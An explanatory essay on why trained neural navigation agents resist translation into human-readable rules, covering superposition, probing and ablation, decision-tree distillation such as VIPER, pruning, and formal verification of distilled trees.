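# Why the learned weights of neural navigation agents resist translation into human-readable rules

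## What a navigation agent learns, and what turning it into rules would require

A neural navigation agent is a program that uses a neural network to move a robot, a vehicle or a simulated body through space. The network receives sensor readings, usually camera images, and outputs a movement. Training, rather than a programmer, determines how the readings lead to the movement. It does this by adjusting the network's *weights*, which are numbers, up to billions of them, that each set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Researchers call the resulting function the agent's *policy*. It maps what the agent senses and remembers to its next action.

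A *rule*, by contrast, pairs an explicit condition with an action ("if a wall blocks the way, turn left"), in terms that a person can understand and check without running the network. Rules would let an engineer find a mistake before the robot makes it. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, has roughly this aim, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Navigation agents are hard to specify this way, and much of the difficulty comes from the ordinary ways engineers build and train them.

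### From camera image to movement

*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with a typical design, trained for PointGoal navigation. In this task, the agent must reach a point in an unfamiliar building without a map, given only the point's distance and direction from the start. At every step the agent receives a 256-by-256 image and a position reading, and uses the reading to compute where the goal now is. The best version uses depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance.

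The image goes first to a convolutional encoder, which slides small grids of weights across it and records how well the patch at each position matches those weights. The output is a stack of grids called *channels*, in which each position corresponds to a place in the image. A unit's *activation* is its value for a particular input.

The encoder's output then enters a recurrent network together with the goal's relative position and the agent's previous action. A recurrent network carries some of its activations, the *hidden state*, from one step to the next as memory. This one is a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory, a common recurrent design) with a 512-dimensional hidden state. A last layer turns the LSTM's output into one score for each of four actions: stop, move forward 0.25 metres, turn left 10 degrees, and turn right 10 degrees. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities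 by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 become about 64, 24, 9 and 3 per cent. The agent picks an action at random using these probabilities, the camera view changes, and the cycle repeats.

Newer agents often replace the recurrent memory with a transformer, which keeps a window of past steps and compares the current step with each of them. *Beyond Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer agent as a baseline for finding named objects. One encoder turns the image into 768 numbers, another turns the object's name into 768 more, and the previous action adds 32. A linear layer compresses these to 512 numbers per step, four transformer layers process up to 500 steps, and a softmax gives probabilities for six actions. Some recent agents still use recurrent memory. *Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order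 Models* (2026) describes a walking robot with a convolutional depth encoder and a two-layer recurrent memory, and *Modernising Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation for Embodied Semantic Scene Graph Generation* (2026) uses a two-layer LSTM.

Reinforcement learning is one of two kinds of training that produce the weights. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward. Wijmans and colleagues rewarded their agent at each step with the reduction in walking distance to the goal minus 0.01, and at the end of the episode with 2.5 times its SPL. SPL, success weighted by path length, is S × l / max(l, p), where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, l is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path taken. Their algorithm, a distributed form of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers that of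 the others. Its training objective gives no further gain for shifting a probability beyond a set limit in one update. After 2.5 billion steps, the agent failed on about one validation episode in a thousand.

In imitation learning, a teacher supplies the correct action and training pushes the network towards it. In *Visual Navigation Transformer with Pose Attention*, Li, Romero and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to copy a planner that computes shortest paths from the true geometry of the building. The transformer reached the goal in 93.3 per cent of test episodes, with an SPL of 90.4 per cent.

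Neither the reward nor the imitation target includes a term for how readable the network's internals are. Two networks that choose the same actions receive the same reward, whether "wall on the left" is represented in a single unit or spread across four hundred.

### A navigator written by hand

Robots navigated by explicit rules long before this. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, considered a point-sized robot that knows its own coordinates and those of the target, notices an obstacle only on touching it, and has a few computer words of memory. One of their procedures, Bug2, fits in two steps:

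1. Move along the straight line from start to target. On reaching the target, stop. On hitting an obstacle, record the hit point and go to step 2.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge, always to the left. On reaching the target, stop. On meeting the start–target line again, nearer to the target than the hit point and with the way ahead clear, return to step 1. On coming back to the hit point, stop, because the target is unreachable.

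Rules in this form make proofs possible. Under Bug1, a related procedure, the robot follows the whole edge of an obstacle, returns to the point nearest the target and leaves from there. Each departure point is therefore closer to the target than the point where the robot hit the obstacle. The distance to the target shrinks from each of these points to the next, so the robot never returns to an obstacle it has left. Its path is at most the straight-line distance from start to target plus one and a half times the perimeters of the obstacles within that distance of the target, because it circles each obstacle once and then travels at most half the perimeter to get back to the departure point.

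A reader can also find the faults in written rules. In an earlier "common sense" version, the robot left the wall as soon as the direction to the target was free, and Lumelsky and Stepanov constructed obstacles that defeat it. The rules' assumptions matter just as much. McGuire, de Croon and Tuyls (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Bug Algorithms for Robot Navigation*, simulated several bug algorithms in hundreds of generated indoor environments and found that performance dropped dramatically with sensor noise, especially when the robot's estimate of its own position drifted. They also found no generally good way to choose between following a wall to the left or to the right.

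A Bug algorithm can be fairly compared with a trained agent that has almost the same information. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave an LSTM agent its position, its heading and the goal, but no camera or touch sensor. In unfamiliar buildings, it reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes, with an SPL of 62.9 per cent. A Bug algorithm with an oracle telling it the better way round each wall always reached the goal, but its SPL was 46 per cent. The agent had also learned to follow walls, so "follow the wall when blocked" describes a good part of its behaviour. But that rule can't explain why its paths were so much shorter, and the rest of its procedure exists only as weights.

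### Three tests for a translation

Rules translated from the agent's weights should be readable by a person, produce the same actions as the network, and continue to do so in environments that weren't used to write them.

Anyone can copy out the network's multiplications and additions as an exact but very long list of instructions. The requirement that rules be readable excludes this list, because it is as hard to understand as the network.

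*Fidelity*, the usual measure of how well the rules match the network, is the share of situations in which both choose the same action. High fidelity can be misleading. With 98 per cent fidelity and independent errors, the chance of a hundred consecutive agreements is only 13 per cent, and one wrong turn can take the robot into rooms where the rules were never compared with the network. Fidelity also gives little weight to rare actions. In a hundred-step episode, a rule set that copies every movement but never issues "stop" has 99 per cent fidelity and a success rate of zero, because PointGoal navigation requires the agent to stop at the goal.

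A translation of an agent into rules should be tested in new buildings, because a memorised route can look like a general rule in the building where the agent learned it. Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single building with fixed coordinates, and it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that building and never in a new one. A list of turns would have been a readable and accurate translation of that agent within its training building. The test is whether the rules match the network's behaviour, so where the network fails in a new building, faithful rules have to fail in the same way.

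### Units without names

Training attaches no labels to units, and even their order is arbitrary. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that the d units in a layer can be ordered in d! ways without changing the function the network computes, whatever the activation function. For 512 units, that number has more than a thousand digits. Reordering units makes a network only slightly harder to interpret, since a meaningful unit keeps its meaning in any position, but mixing units together is a greater obstacle.

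Suppose two hidden units represent "wall on left" and "wall on right", each 1 when the wall is there and 0 otherwise. The score for turning right is the first minus the second, so the output weights are 1 and −1, and the rule is easy to read from them. If we rotate the hidden layer by 30 degrees, the first new unit is 0.866 × left − 0.5 × right, and the second is 0.5 × left + 0.866 × right. To keep the score the same, the output weights must become 1.366 and −0.366.

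| Walls present | Original units | Score for turning right | Rotated units | Score for turning right | Same, with negative units cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.866, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right only | 0, 1 | −1 | −0.5, 0.866 | −1 | −0.317 |
| Both | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.366, 1.366 | 0 | 0 |

The rotated network behaves identically to the original in every situation, but neither of its units has a plain meaning. A weight of −0.366 on "half of left plus most of right" is not a human-readable rule. The training objective does not favour the readable version over the rotated one.

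For linear layers this freedom is exact, and it extends well beyond rotations. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that multiplying the incoming weights by any invertible matrix and the outgoing weights by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. Nonlinear units restrict this freedom. The most common, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and the last column of the table shows the effect of inserting it after the rotation. With a wall on the right only, the score for turning right rises from −1 to −0.317. If going straight scored −0.5, the robot would now favour turning into the wall. ReLU units still allow positive rescaling, such as doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones, and tanh units allow a change of sign, but neither operation blends one unit with another.

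*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that a layer has a *privileged basis* if its activation function singles out individual units in this way. It counts the main data stream of a transformer among the places without one. Zhao and colleagues show that attention, the transformer's comparison step, keeps the full linear freedom between the two sets of weights that it compares. An agent with a transformer memory therefore has parts in which single coordinates need not mean anything. In convolutional and recurrent parts, individual units are at least reasonable places to look for meaning.

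### Shared and duplicated units

Individual units in a navigation agent's network can sometimes be interpreted. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, examined agents in simulated rooms and found one memory unit whose activity tended to rise when the target object was visible and another whose activity rose when an obstacle stood ahead. But many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so each unit takes part in several. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that such a layer cannot give every feature its own unit.

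Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

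An ideal pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbour and as a negative number on the other two. Subtracting 0.31 everywhere and setting negatives to zero leaves only the true feature, shrunk to 0.69. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, each with value 1, their sum points at the corner between them. The same procedure then leaves only the middle feature, which is absent, and removes the two that are present. A network can tolerate this error if the two features rarely occur together, but a person reading its units always has to allow for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same tradeoff in general terms, in which the nonlinear step suppresses small and rare interference but also shrinks the real values.

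Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, but there is now some evidence from robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) searched OpenVLA, a model that moves a robot arm in response to images and written instructions, for single units that track one nameable fact, such as "object grasped". No unit's label held up on new starting positions and an unseen task, but labels did hold up for directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a few active features. This fits superposition, but the features could instead just be rotated relative to the units, as in the rotation example, a simpler possibility that Bereska and Gavves also list.

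The opposite problem is that several units can duplicate one feature. If a unit with an output weight of 1 is split into two identical copies with output weights of 3 and −2, the network's behaviour does not change. But someone who reads the copies separately will find strong evidence for turning right in one and strong evidence against it in the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of behaviour-preserving changes affects the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. These changes can make two networks that compute the same function look almost unrelated inside, as judged by which inputs produce similar activity. The spare units in a large network allow more of this variation. The paper also gives a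 partial remedy. Under suitable conditions, choosing the version with the smallest weights leaves a unique pattern of similarities, in which features count according to their contribution to the output.

### Memory and continuous inputs

Even if each unit in a network had one clear meaning, the network would not reduce to a short table of situations and actions. An agent that sees the same view of a corridor twice may need to go forward the first time and turn back the second, after reaching a dead end. Zhang and colleagues define their agent's action as a function of every image and action so far, because the current view does not reveal the layout or the object's location. Wijmans and colleagues measured how much history their blind agents use by limiting how many steps the agents could remember. Success fell to nearly zero when only the current step was available, and performance kept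 improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. Rules for such an agent would need conditions such as "if the left branch led to a dead end". If the agent stores that fact at all, it does so in its hidden state, as numbers that would also have to be translated.

The inputs are also hard to express as rules, because a 256-by-256 depth image contains 65,536 continuously varying distances, whereas a condition such as "wall on left" is either true or false. A translator must choose a threshold for that condition, such as 40 or 60 centimetres, but the network may have no threshold there. Its output for turning right may increase smoothly as the wall gets nearer, and may also depend on the robot's heading. A ReLU layer can be written as exact rules, because each unit is either on or off and the layer is linear for any fixed on-off pattern. But 512 units allow up to 2^512 patterns, so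 practical methods merge these into far fewer cases, for instance with a decision tree, and lose some fidelity to the network.

### Probes, ablations and steering

In the rotated network, "wall on left" still equals 0.866 times the first unit plus 0.5 times the second, and a researcher who knows where the walls are can find those two numbers by fitting a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a known fact from a network's activations. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell from a blind agent's memory whether the last move had ended in a collision. The agent had no collision sensor, yet the probe was right 98 per cent of the time on new data, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports linear probes that decode a foraging agent's position up to 50–100 steps into the past and future.

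A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it or that training put it there. Dwivedi and colleagues found that probes of their PointGoal agents could predict which nearby spots were reachable, but so could probes of agents that had never trained on the task. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since a more flexible probe might succeed.

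To show that an agent uses the information its network carries, researchers have to intervene on the network. In *ablation*, they disable chosen units or channels and record how behaviour changes. Dwivedi and colleagues disabled units in a PointGoal agent by fixing each one at its average value. Performance dropped drastically when they disabled six units that carried the distance to the target, but barely changed when they disabled 50 that carried reachability. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, likewise found that disturbing the most informative dimensions of a maze agent's memory sharply degraded its navigation.

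The effect of ablating units doesn't reliably show what they do. Ablation may have no effect only because a duplicate took over, and a large effect may come from something else the same units encode. When Dwivedi and colleagues disabled the 50 units most useful for predicting distance from the *start*, success fell almost to zero because those 50 included the six target-distance units.

*Steering* changes a network's activations as it runs, without changing its weights, to produce an intended change in behaviour. It tests a more specific claim than ablation, because the researcher predicts a particular action rather than just some damage. In OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues held single named features at a high value, and the arm moved as the name predicted for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps with the predicted movement rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. This shows that these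 features can drive the action. It is less certain that they normally do, because the network may seldom produce such high values itself, and other features may lead to the same movement.

The same experiment on a second robot model, π0.5, shows why translating a network into rules requires evidence from both correlation and intervention. One feature was reliably active when the arm moved in a particular direction along an axis. But when the researchers forced that feature high, the share of steps in that direction fell from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 when they forced random features instead. The feature did influence movement, but a rule based on the correlation alone would have sent the arm the wrong way.

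## Extracting decision trees and programs from trained policies

One way to avoid interpreting a network's weights is to copy its behaviour. In *distillation*, a researcher records the network's actions in many situations and trains a simpler model to choose the same actions. The simpler model is usually a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests such as "is the nearest obstacle closer than half a metre?". Every route through the flowchart ends at a *leaf*, which holds an action, so each route is a rule. The tests and leaves together are the tree's nodes, and a tree with n tests has n + 1 leaves.

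### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the algorithm behind much of the later work. It deals with the problem that one mistake can take the robot somewhere the network never went, where a tree trained only on the network's own journeys has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore collects examples from the tree's journeys as well:

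1. Run the network, and record each state together with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down, each time choosing the test that best separates examples with different actions.
3. Put the tree in control and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. Label each one with the action the network would have chosen there.
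4. Add the new pairs to the old ones, fit a new tree to the whole collection, and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

So far this is an older algorithm, DAgger. VIPER's addition is to make some states count for more. Before fitting each tree, it draws training pairs at random from the collection, with a probability proportional to

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

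Q(s, a) is the total reward the network would collect if it took action a in state s and then acted as usual. V(s) is the total if it also took its usual action in s. The weight is therefore the reward the network would lose by taking the worst action in that state. Suppose that in an open corridor the network's usual action leads to a total of 10 and the worst alternative to 9.5, so the weight is 0.5. At the top of a staircase, turning away still leads to 10 but moving forward leads to −40, so the weight is 50 and the staircase is a hundred times as likely to enter the training set. For networks that do not estimate these totals, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q.

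"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" gives more weight to states where a wrong action loses more reward, and justifies this with a small example that can be pictured as a corridor. The agent starts in the middle. The best reward lies through an opening just before the left end, and a slightly smaller one lies at the right end. The network goes left and takes the opening. A copy that always goes left disagrees with the network only at the opening but earns nothing, while a copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

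Trained agents show the same gap between fidelity and success. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a tree for the Atari game Road Runner that matched its network only 54.7 per cent of the time yet outscored it. In Ms. Pac-Man, a simple statistical model with 82.9 per cent fidelity played badly. Researchers therefore have to decide whether a tree should control the agent well or describe the network accurately. VIPER's weights favour control, as does *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), which distils a balancing controller into a tree of at most seven levels. The paper monitors fidelity but evaluates the tree mainly by whether it keeps its balance for 1,000 steps in 50 consecutive episodes.

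### Tree sizes, and what the trees received as input

Bastani and colleagues report how well their trees performed rather than how often they agreed with the network:

| Task | Numbers the tree receives | Nodes | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart) | 4 | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (one paddle and a wall) | 5 | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 7 | 769 | 21 | 21 |
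| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 17 | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The weighting produced much smaller trees. To reach a perfect score of 21 in Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. A score of 20 took VIPER 127 nodes, so gaining the last point required a tree about six times as large.

None of these trees took pixels as input. The Atari Pong network took images, but its tree received seven numbers extracted from them, which described the position and motion of the ball and the paddle. Separate software found the ball, so the tree replaced only the part of the network that decides how to move.

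Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021), in *XAI-N*, applied VIPER to a wheeled robot that moves among pedestrians. Their tree received 213 numbers, including a grid of where obstacles stood and moved, and chose among six actions. Under the original network, the robot sometimes froze permanently in front of an obstacle. In the tree, they could search for the leaves that caused this, which chose "stop" when obstacles were not moving. They changed the action in those leaves to a turn away from the side with more obstacles. They also ran the tree in simulation to find the parts that made the robot swing from side to side, and gave those parts gentler movements. Neither repair required retraining. Both are good evidence that rules are useful in practice even when nobody reads all of them, because an engineer can search for the conditions and actions that produce a known fault.

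### A drone team's rules, counted

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) gives enough detail to work out what a complete reading would involve. In the task, a team of drones, five in the main experiment, moves around a 20-by-20 grid to capture three stationary targets. Each drone can stay or move in one of four directions, and can send one of 128 messages to nearby drones. Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and fitted one decision tree per drone. Each tree took 50 hand-designed features as input, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in range.

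| Maximum depth | Tests per tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not given | 91.2% |
| 12 | not given | 95.4% |
| 15 | about 1,800 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | 98.3% |

At depth 15, one drone's tree contains about 1,801 rules. A tree with that many rules averages at least 10.8 conditions per rule, so the full list has between 19,600 and 27,000 conditions. Reading the tree as a flowchart is quicker because rules share their early tests, but at ten seconds a test it would still take five hours, and there are four more drones. Increasing the depth to 20 more than doubles the reading and adds only 0.4 percentage points of fidelity.

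Even then, the reader would have trouble saying what the drone does. Distance to the nearest target accounts for 18 per cent of the tests, so about 320 of them compare that distance with a threshold, each under different circumstances. Any single decision is much easier to follow, since it involves at most 15 tests. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. This works for dangers the auditor already has in mind.

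A larger tree model does not always match the network better. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a power-grid controller into a tree of 199 nodes, which matched the network's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states. A set of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes between them matched it in only 63.3 per cent. The researchers think the likely reason is that they sampled the training labels from the network's action probabilities, so the same state could carry conflicting labels, and the larger model averaged over them. Many navigation agents, including the PointGoal agent described earlier, also sample their actions, so a rule that always gives one action for a state can at best reproduce their most likely choice.

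### Why pixels make trees explode

Roth and colleagues note that a camera image could be flattened into a list of numbers for a tree to use. The tree would then need a separate rule for each position where a feature could appear. In an image with a single row of pixels, each either open (1) or blocked (0), a doorway could be defined as any two neighbouring open pixels. A rule for a doorway at the far left tests pixels 1 and 2. If the robot turns slightly and the doorway shifts by one pixel, another rule has to test pixels 2 and 3. A convolution can detect the doorway at every position with the same two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, which the weighted sum of the two pixels must exceed.

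A decision tree does worse than a plain list of rules. An efficient tree starts with pixel 2. If that pixel is blocked, pixel 1 no longer matters and the search continues from pixel 3. If it is open, the tree tests both neighbours and, when both are blocked, continues from pixel 4. The branches that continue from pixels 3 and 4 each need their own copy of almost all the remaining tests.

| Pixels in the row | Numbers in the convolution | Rules in a plain list | Tests in the tree |
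|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 7 | 22 |
| 16 | 3 | 15 | 234 |
| 32 | 3 | 31 | 21,317 |

Reordering the tests cannot prevent this growth. Every row that contains no doorway but would gain one if any blocked pixel opened needs its own leaf. A leaf that covered two such rows would also cover the row that combines their open pixels, and that row has a doorway. There are 7,739 such rows with 32 pixels and more than 10³¹ with 256. A tree distilled from real images would be far smaller, since it needs leaves only for what appeared in training, but it could then miss a doorway in a position absent from the training images.

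Pagallo calls this the replication problem in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*: a short either-or rule may have no concise tree if each test can use only one of the original inputs. The remedy is to test more meaningful features. In *Boolean Feature Discovery in Empirical Learning*, Pagallo and Haussler (1990) used algorithms that construct combined features while building the tree. The algorithms outperformed a standard tree algorithm on small random either-or rules. If "doorway present" is already available as a feature, the tree for the row of pixels needs only one test.

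### Why a larger tree cannot replace memory

A tree that receives only the current input also has a limit that adding nodes cannot remove, because it must output the same action every time the view is the same. If memory leads the network to go forward on 60 of 100 occasions with the same view and turn back on the other 40, the tree's fidelity for that view cannot exceed 60 per cent.

To do better, the tree needs inputs that summarise the past. Farooq and Iqbal used trees to copy recurrent networks and gave them two such inputs, the reward over the last five steps and the variety of the last five actions. These and similar history features made up less than 5 per cent of the trees' tests. They conclude that the current positions, messages and captured targets carried most of what the policy needed. This is plausible on an open grid where each drone knows its own coordinates, but the result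 is weak evidence about agents that search buildings and draw on much longer histories. A tree could instead receive the network's hidden state, but it would then test unnamed units, for example whether unit 317 is above 0.2.

### Programs, and how to measure whether they are readable

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared decision trees with other kinds of short program in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled trained networks into about 40,000 small policies of four kinds: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and very small neural networks. They then rewrote policies as plain Python with every operation spelled out, so that library calls would not hide the complexity of any kind.

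One of their examples controls a car that has to rock its way out of a valley. It computes three scores from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

This is the whole policy, but its strategy is not obvious. Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, the first score is higher than the third when v is below about −0.009. The second score is the highest only near top speed. So the car pushes left when it is already rolling left and otherwise nearly always pushes right, which builds up the swing. Deriving this rule from the nine numbers took some algebra, and the velocity threshold still changes with position.

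Kohler and colleagues measured readability without human readers. They used the time a program takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of following a single decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. The two measures can rank policies differently. Trees are faster than small networks because each decision uses only one path, but a network can be smaller in bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of program was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of readability and reward for a simulated moon lander, and a tree did for Pong.

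When Kohler and colleagues predicted computing time from the properties of each task, the number of inputs accounted for 81 per cent of the predictive importance. Some fairly readable programs solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, but no program of any kind solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. The inputs were already lists of objects rather than pixels.

Neither measure accounts for whether the terms mean anything to the reader. A test on "distance to wall" takes about the same time and space as a test on "unit 317". Kohler and colleagues found that their measures agree with earlier user studies on broad points, such as trees being easier to follow than networks, but they did not test their own programs on people.

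### Pruning

If a tree is too large to read, parts of it may be unnecessary. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled networks for ten standard control tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then cut them back. Their most successful method counts how often the policy visits each node and removes the least visited ones in batches. Because a rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a crash, the method then runs the smaller tree and accepts the cut only if the reward stays above a limit. Otherwise, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

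For a moon lander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned an average reward of 236.5, about 90 per cent of the network's. A tree with 32 leaves, few enough for a person to read, still earned 206.4, just above the 200 that counts as solving the task. Performance was uneven between these sizes, with a reward of only 137.9 at 116 leaves, and individual episodes varied so much at every size that small differences mean little. On harder tasks, even the unpruned trees did much worse than the networks. The tree for the half-cheetah earned 5,023 against the network's 8,898, and the one for a two-legged walker earned 1,815 against 3,917.

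Pruning makes the tree a less faithful description of the network because the acceptance test uses reward. A cut that changes many actions still passes if the new actions earn enough reward. In one lander task, the tree outscored its network 233 to 149 before any pruning. The higher score is good for control, but it shows that the tree and the network behaved differently. Ringer and Tokic did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better, and they note that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

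### Rules for part of a policy

Researchers can also keep rules short by not trying to cover every situation. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues extracted only rules that were accurate and applied often, including rules about what an agent avoids. For example, a Pac-Man agent yielded the rule "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". They then extended such rules by symmetry, for example to the other three directions, and forced the agent to obey them. Where the agent's reward rose, the network had learned a rule for one direction but not for the others. They found such weaknesses in eleven simulated environments, including highway driving. A trained network may therefore lack the general rule a person would expect, and a faithful translation would have to list the exceptions.

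In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explained individual decisions by taking the path through a distilled tree that led to the current action and having a language model put it into words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's next actions more accurately. For much of the evaluation, though, the agents followed hand-written strategies, so that the researchers would know the true reasons for each action. The results show that a path can convey a strategy to a reader, but they are weaker evidence that a tree captures the reasons behind a neural network's choices.

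In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained compact controllers and fitted a separate decision tree to each internal unit to predict its activation from facts about the world. Each path in a tree is a small logic program, a set of conditions joined by "and". A second model infers the path from the activation, so it can identify the likely situation while the robot runs.

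One of the study's controllers steered a car from camera images. The decision tree for one of its units tests whether the car is left or right of the lane centre, whether it is more than 0.2 metres off, and whether its heading is off by more than 0.1 radians. Across the architectures tested, each driving unit needed only about four to six rules, with around two conditions per rule. The rules did not fully explain a unit's activation, which still varied across situations covered by the same rule, with a standard deviation of roughly 8 to 14 per cent of its range, depending on the architecture.

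These rules are the most encouraging result of this group because they are short and come from a network that takes images. But they describe when each unit is active, not how the units together produce a steering command, and they treat each moment separately. The trees also used the car's true position and heading, supplied by the simulator, instead of the images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that facts chosen in advance by people may not be enough to express what the policy has learned.

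### What a proof about a tree covers

Bastani and colleagues preferred trees because a computer can check them even if no person reads them. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs, so a program can calculate exactly how far an input must change before the action changes. For Atari Pong, this took under three seconds for each of five states. On a neural network with the same inputs, the checking tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

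For toy Pong, researchers used a solver to search for any starting position from which a decision tree extracted from a neural network would lose. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree, then used the solver to prove that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, which was introduced when it was copied into a tree. The proof applies only to the repaired tree and does not rule out other faults the network may have.

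An engineer who discards the network and runs the tree avoids this problem. Farooq and Iqbal wanted to keep the networks and extend the trees' guarantee to them. They turned their trees into a probabilistic model and checked 18 properties, of which 16 held, including all five that concerned safety. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. Their bound for the original networks adds the disagreement rate to this probability at each of 200 steps, which gives 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. As a probability can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing. They relied instead on 10,000 simulated episodes, in which the networks collided 0.2 per cent of the time. That is reassuring for the starting positions they simulated, but it doesn't prove the networks safe. The match was also looser for other properties. For example, the model predicted that the team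 would capture all three targets in 43.8 per cent of episodes, and the networks did so in 48.2 per cent.

Verification therefore answers a worry about safety without making the policy understandable. A solver can work through 1,800 tests that no engineer will read.

### Whether the difficulty has moved into vision

Farooq and Iqbal measured how much their features contributed. With the drones' 14 raw sensor values, a tree of depth 15 reached 78.2 per cent fidelity. Adding spatial features such as distances raised this to 89.4 per cent, information about messages to 94.7, and information about the task to 97.9. Good features make a tree of a given size more faithful. A few lines of code can compute them on a grid, but a robot with a camera in an unfamiliar building has to get "distance to the nearest obstacle" from the image, usually through another neural network.

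*ConceptTree* (2026) makes this division explicit for robot arms. A learned model converts the robot's observations into named concepts, and a tree tests those concepts to choose the next skill. A user can change a concept and immediately see how the decision changes. Users can inspect the tree, but the learned model still determines whether a concept applies in a given scene.

Bastani and colleagues consider hand-made inputs a reasonable limitation for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of the world in those terms anyway. This is fair for a proof, which can state its assumptions, but a tree built on such inputs is an incomplete translation of a camera-driven agent because it leaves out the part that processes the images, which make up most of the inputs. Translation can be difficult even without vision. The half-cheetah's tree needed 9,757 nodes, and no program in Kohler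 and colleagues' collection solved Seaquest, although both tasks came with their features already extracted.

Hand-made features can also hide the network's mistakes. Suppose a camera-driven robot mistakes glass doors for openings and drives into them. A decision tree that receives true distances from a simulator cannot tell a glass door from a wall. In most of its close-range examples, the network turned away from a wall, so the tree turns away from glass doors too. The tree is safer than the network, but it doesn't reveal the network's fault. To describe that fault, the rules would have to use the features computed by the network's vision layers, and finding those features requires examining the network's internals.

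## Two game networks: a maze solver and a platform runner

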